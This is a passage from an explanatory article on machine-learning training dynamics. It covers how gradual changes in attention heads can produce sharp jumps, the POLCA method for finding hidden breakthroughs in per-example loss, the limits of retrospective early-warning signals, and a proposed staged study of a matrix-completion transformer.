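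Following single components can also fail because there may be no sudden change in any of them. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually became induction heads. The heads' effects largely added up, and the model's overall behaviour changed sharply.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a wrong answer starts 5 logits ahead of the right one, and ten heads each add up to 1 logit to the right answer. When every head is at 30% of its full strength, the right answer is still 2 logits behind, with a probability of 12%. At 70%, it is 2 logits ahead, with a probability of 88%. The probability rises this much even though no head changes suddenly and no single head could close the gap. But the loss on the right answer would fall more evenly than its probability rises, so simple addition explains a jump in accuracy better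 than it explains the matrix model's drop in loss.

### Abrupt changes that the average hides

A smooth loss curve can hide many sudden changes. Suppose the loss is an average over 100 kinds of example, and each kind's loss falls from 1 to 0 in a single step, at a different time for each kind. The average then never falls by more than 0.01 in one step.

One remedy is to record the loss on each example and group the examples whose curves have similar shapes. This fails when an example depends on several skills. To get the tens digit of 347 + 285, a model has to add 4 and 8 and also carry 1 from the units. A single loss curve for that digit combines the model's progress on both skills.

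Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, introduced a method called POLCA that also splits each example's loss by direction in the space of the model's weights. Suppose training moves the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$ of length 1, the change in loss due to movement along $b$ is approximately

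$$\big(b \cdot \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big),$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along $b$, and the second is the distance that the weights moved along it. With a slope of −0.5 and a movement of 0.02, for instance, this direction lowers the loss by 0.01.

Adding up these changes over training gives one curve for each pair of example and direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the loss was most sharply curved at successive checkpoints and dropped those that did not lower the loss overall. They then grouped the examples separately for each direction.

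They tested the method on a three-layer transformer that adds three-digit numbers, measuring 5,000 output digits every 20 steps. The table compares POLCA with grouping by ordinary loss curves and with an older method that uses individual weights as the directions. The last column shows the share of groups whose main change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups that change after step 1,000 |
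| --- | --- | --- |
| Each example's loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

POLCA separated carrying from the rest of addition without being given carrying as a category. The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, however, because a method that forms groups along many directions has more chances to produce a group made up almost entirely of carries. The last column also doesn't measure how sudden a change is, because Kangaslahti and colleagues date changes with the formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT. The plotted curves are better evidence that some of the changes were abrupt.

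They also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, was places where the model has to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The researchers refined these descriptions by hand and did not test whether blocking movement along a direction would stop the model from learning the corresponding skill.

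The method needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and so far Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models. They also consider it an open question how best to choose the directions. Their results are a reason not to treat a language model's smooth loss curve, such as Pythia's, as evidence that nothing changed abruptly.

### Early warnings found after the event

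If a model's internals change before its behaviour does, monitoring them might give early warning of a new ability. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for this, including evidence from progress measures, is retrospective.

The local learning coefficient, a typical case, estimates how flat the loss landscape is around a model's current weights. In transformers, its curve changes direction at about the times known structures form, but researchers matched the two only after training. Barez and colleagues know of no case where anyone used it to predict a transition.

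Warning signs seem more reliable than they are when researchers look for them by working backward from known transitions. This method leaves out false alarms, where the sign appeared but no transition followed. Researchers can also choose, from many possible measures, the one that happened to change first.

Some forecasts of behaviour come closer to a real test. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which researchers fine-tune small models on a task, measure how much earlier the ability appears, and use this to estimate whether it will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. The method needs no knowledge of the models' internals, so it would be a natural alternative to any internal warning sign.

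In a prospective test, researchers would fix the measure, the threshold and the definition of a transition before starting new training runs. At a set step, they would record the probability $p$ that a transition will occur within a stated period, and only then continue training. The test should include some runs that never undergo the transition, so that false alarms count. Researchers could score the forecasts by averaging $(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the transition occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the transition occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

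The score means little unless it is compared with that of a simple forecast. If the loss in earlier runs always dropped between steps 13,000 and 17,000, anyone could predict at step 12,000, without looking inside the model, that a new run's loss will drop within 5,000 steps.

### A better study of the matrix model

The matrix model would be a good place to try all this, because Gopalani and colleagues needed only one GPU to train it. A study could proceed in four stages:

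1. **Pilot runs.** Train ten models from different random seeds and save each one every 50 steps, which gives 1,000 checkpoints per run. Save the optimiser's state as well, so that training can resume from any checkpoint. Record the masked error separately for gaps with many and few visible entries in their row and column, in case one large drop consists of several smaller ones. Line the runs up by the time of their own drop, since averaging runs that drop at different steps would make a sharp change look gradual.
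2. **A rule for choosing heads.** A fixed list of heads would not carry over to new runs, because the heads that follow columns may be in different places. The researchers would instead write down a rule, such as "at least half of the attention goes to observed entries in the same column". They would apply it during the plateau, at the drop and at the end, choose heads on one set of matrices and measure their effect on another. Random sets of heads from the same layers would serve as a comparison.
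3. **Changes during training.** In new runs, penalise attention to the current column from the start, and in some of them lift the penalty at steps chosen in advance. In control runs, penalise a similar amount of attention to unrelated entries. If column attention drives the drop, the penalised runs should drop late or not at all, while the controls should drop at about the usual time.
4. **Recorded forecasts.** In a further set of unaltered runs, pause every 1,000 steps and record the probability of a drop within the next 2,000. Make one forecast from the timing of the pilot runs, one from the loss so far and one from the amount of column attention. Include some models with hidden states too small for the task.

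The third stage is necessary because ablating a finished model shows only what it needs at that point, as Barez and colleagues explain. Ablation cannot show that an ability appeared because a mechanism formed. Olsson and colleagues' change of architecture gives stronger evidence of that causal link for induction heads, because it also let one-layer models use context in a way they otherwise never learn to.

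Even if column attention rises before the drop in every run, the fourth stage could show that it has no practical use as an early warning. This would happen if forecasts based on column attention scored no better than forecasts based on the pilot runs' timing or on the loss.
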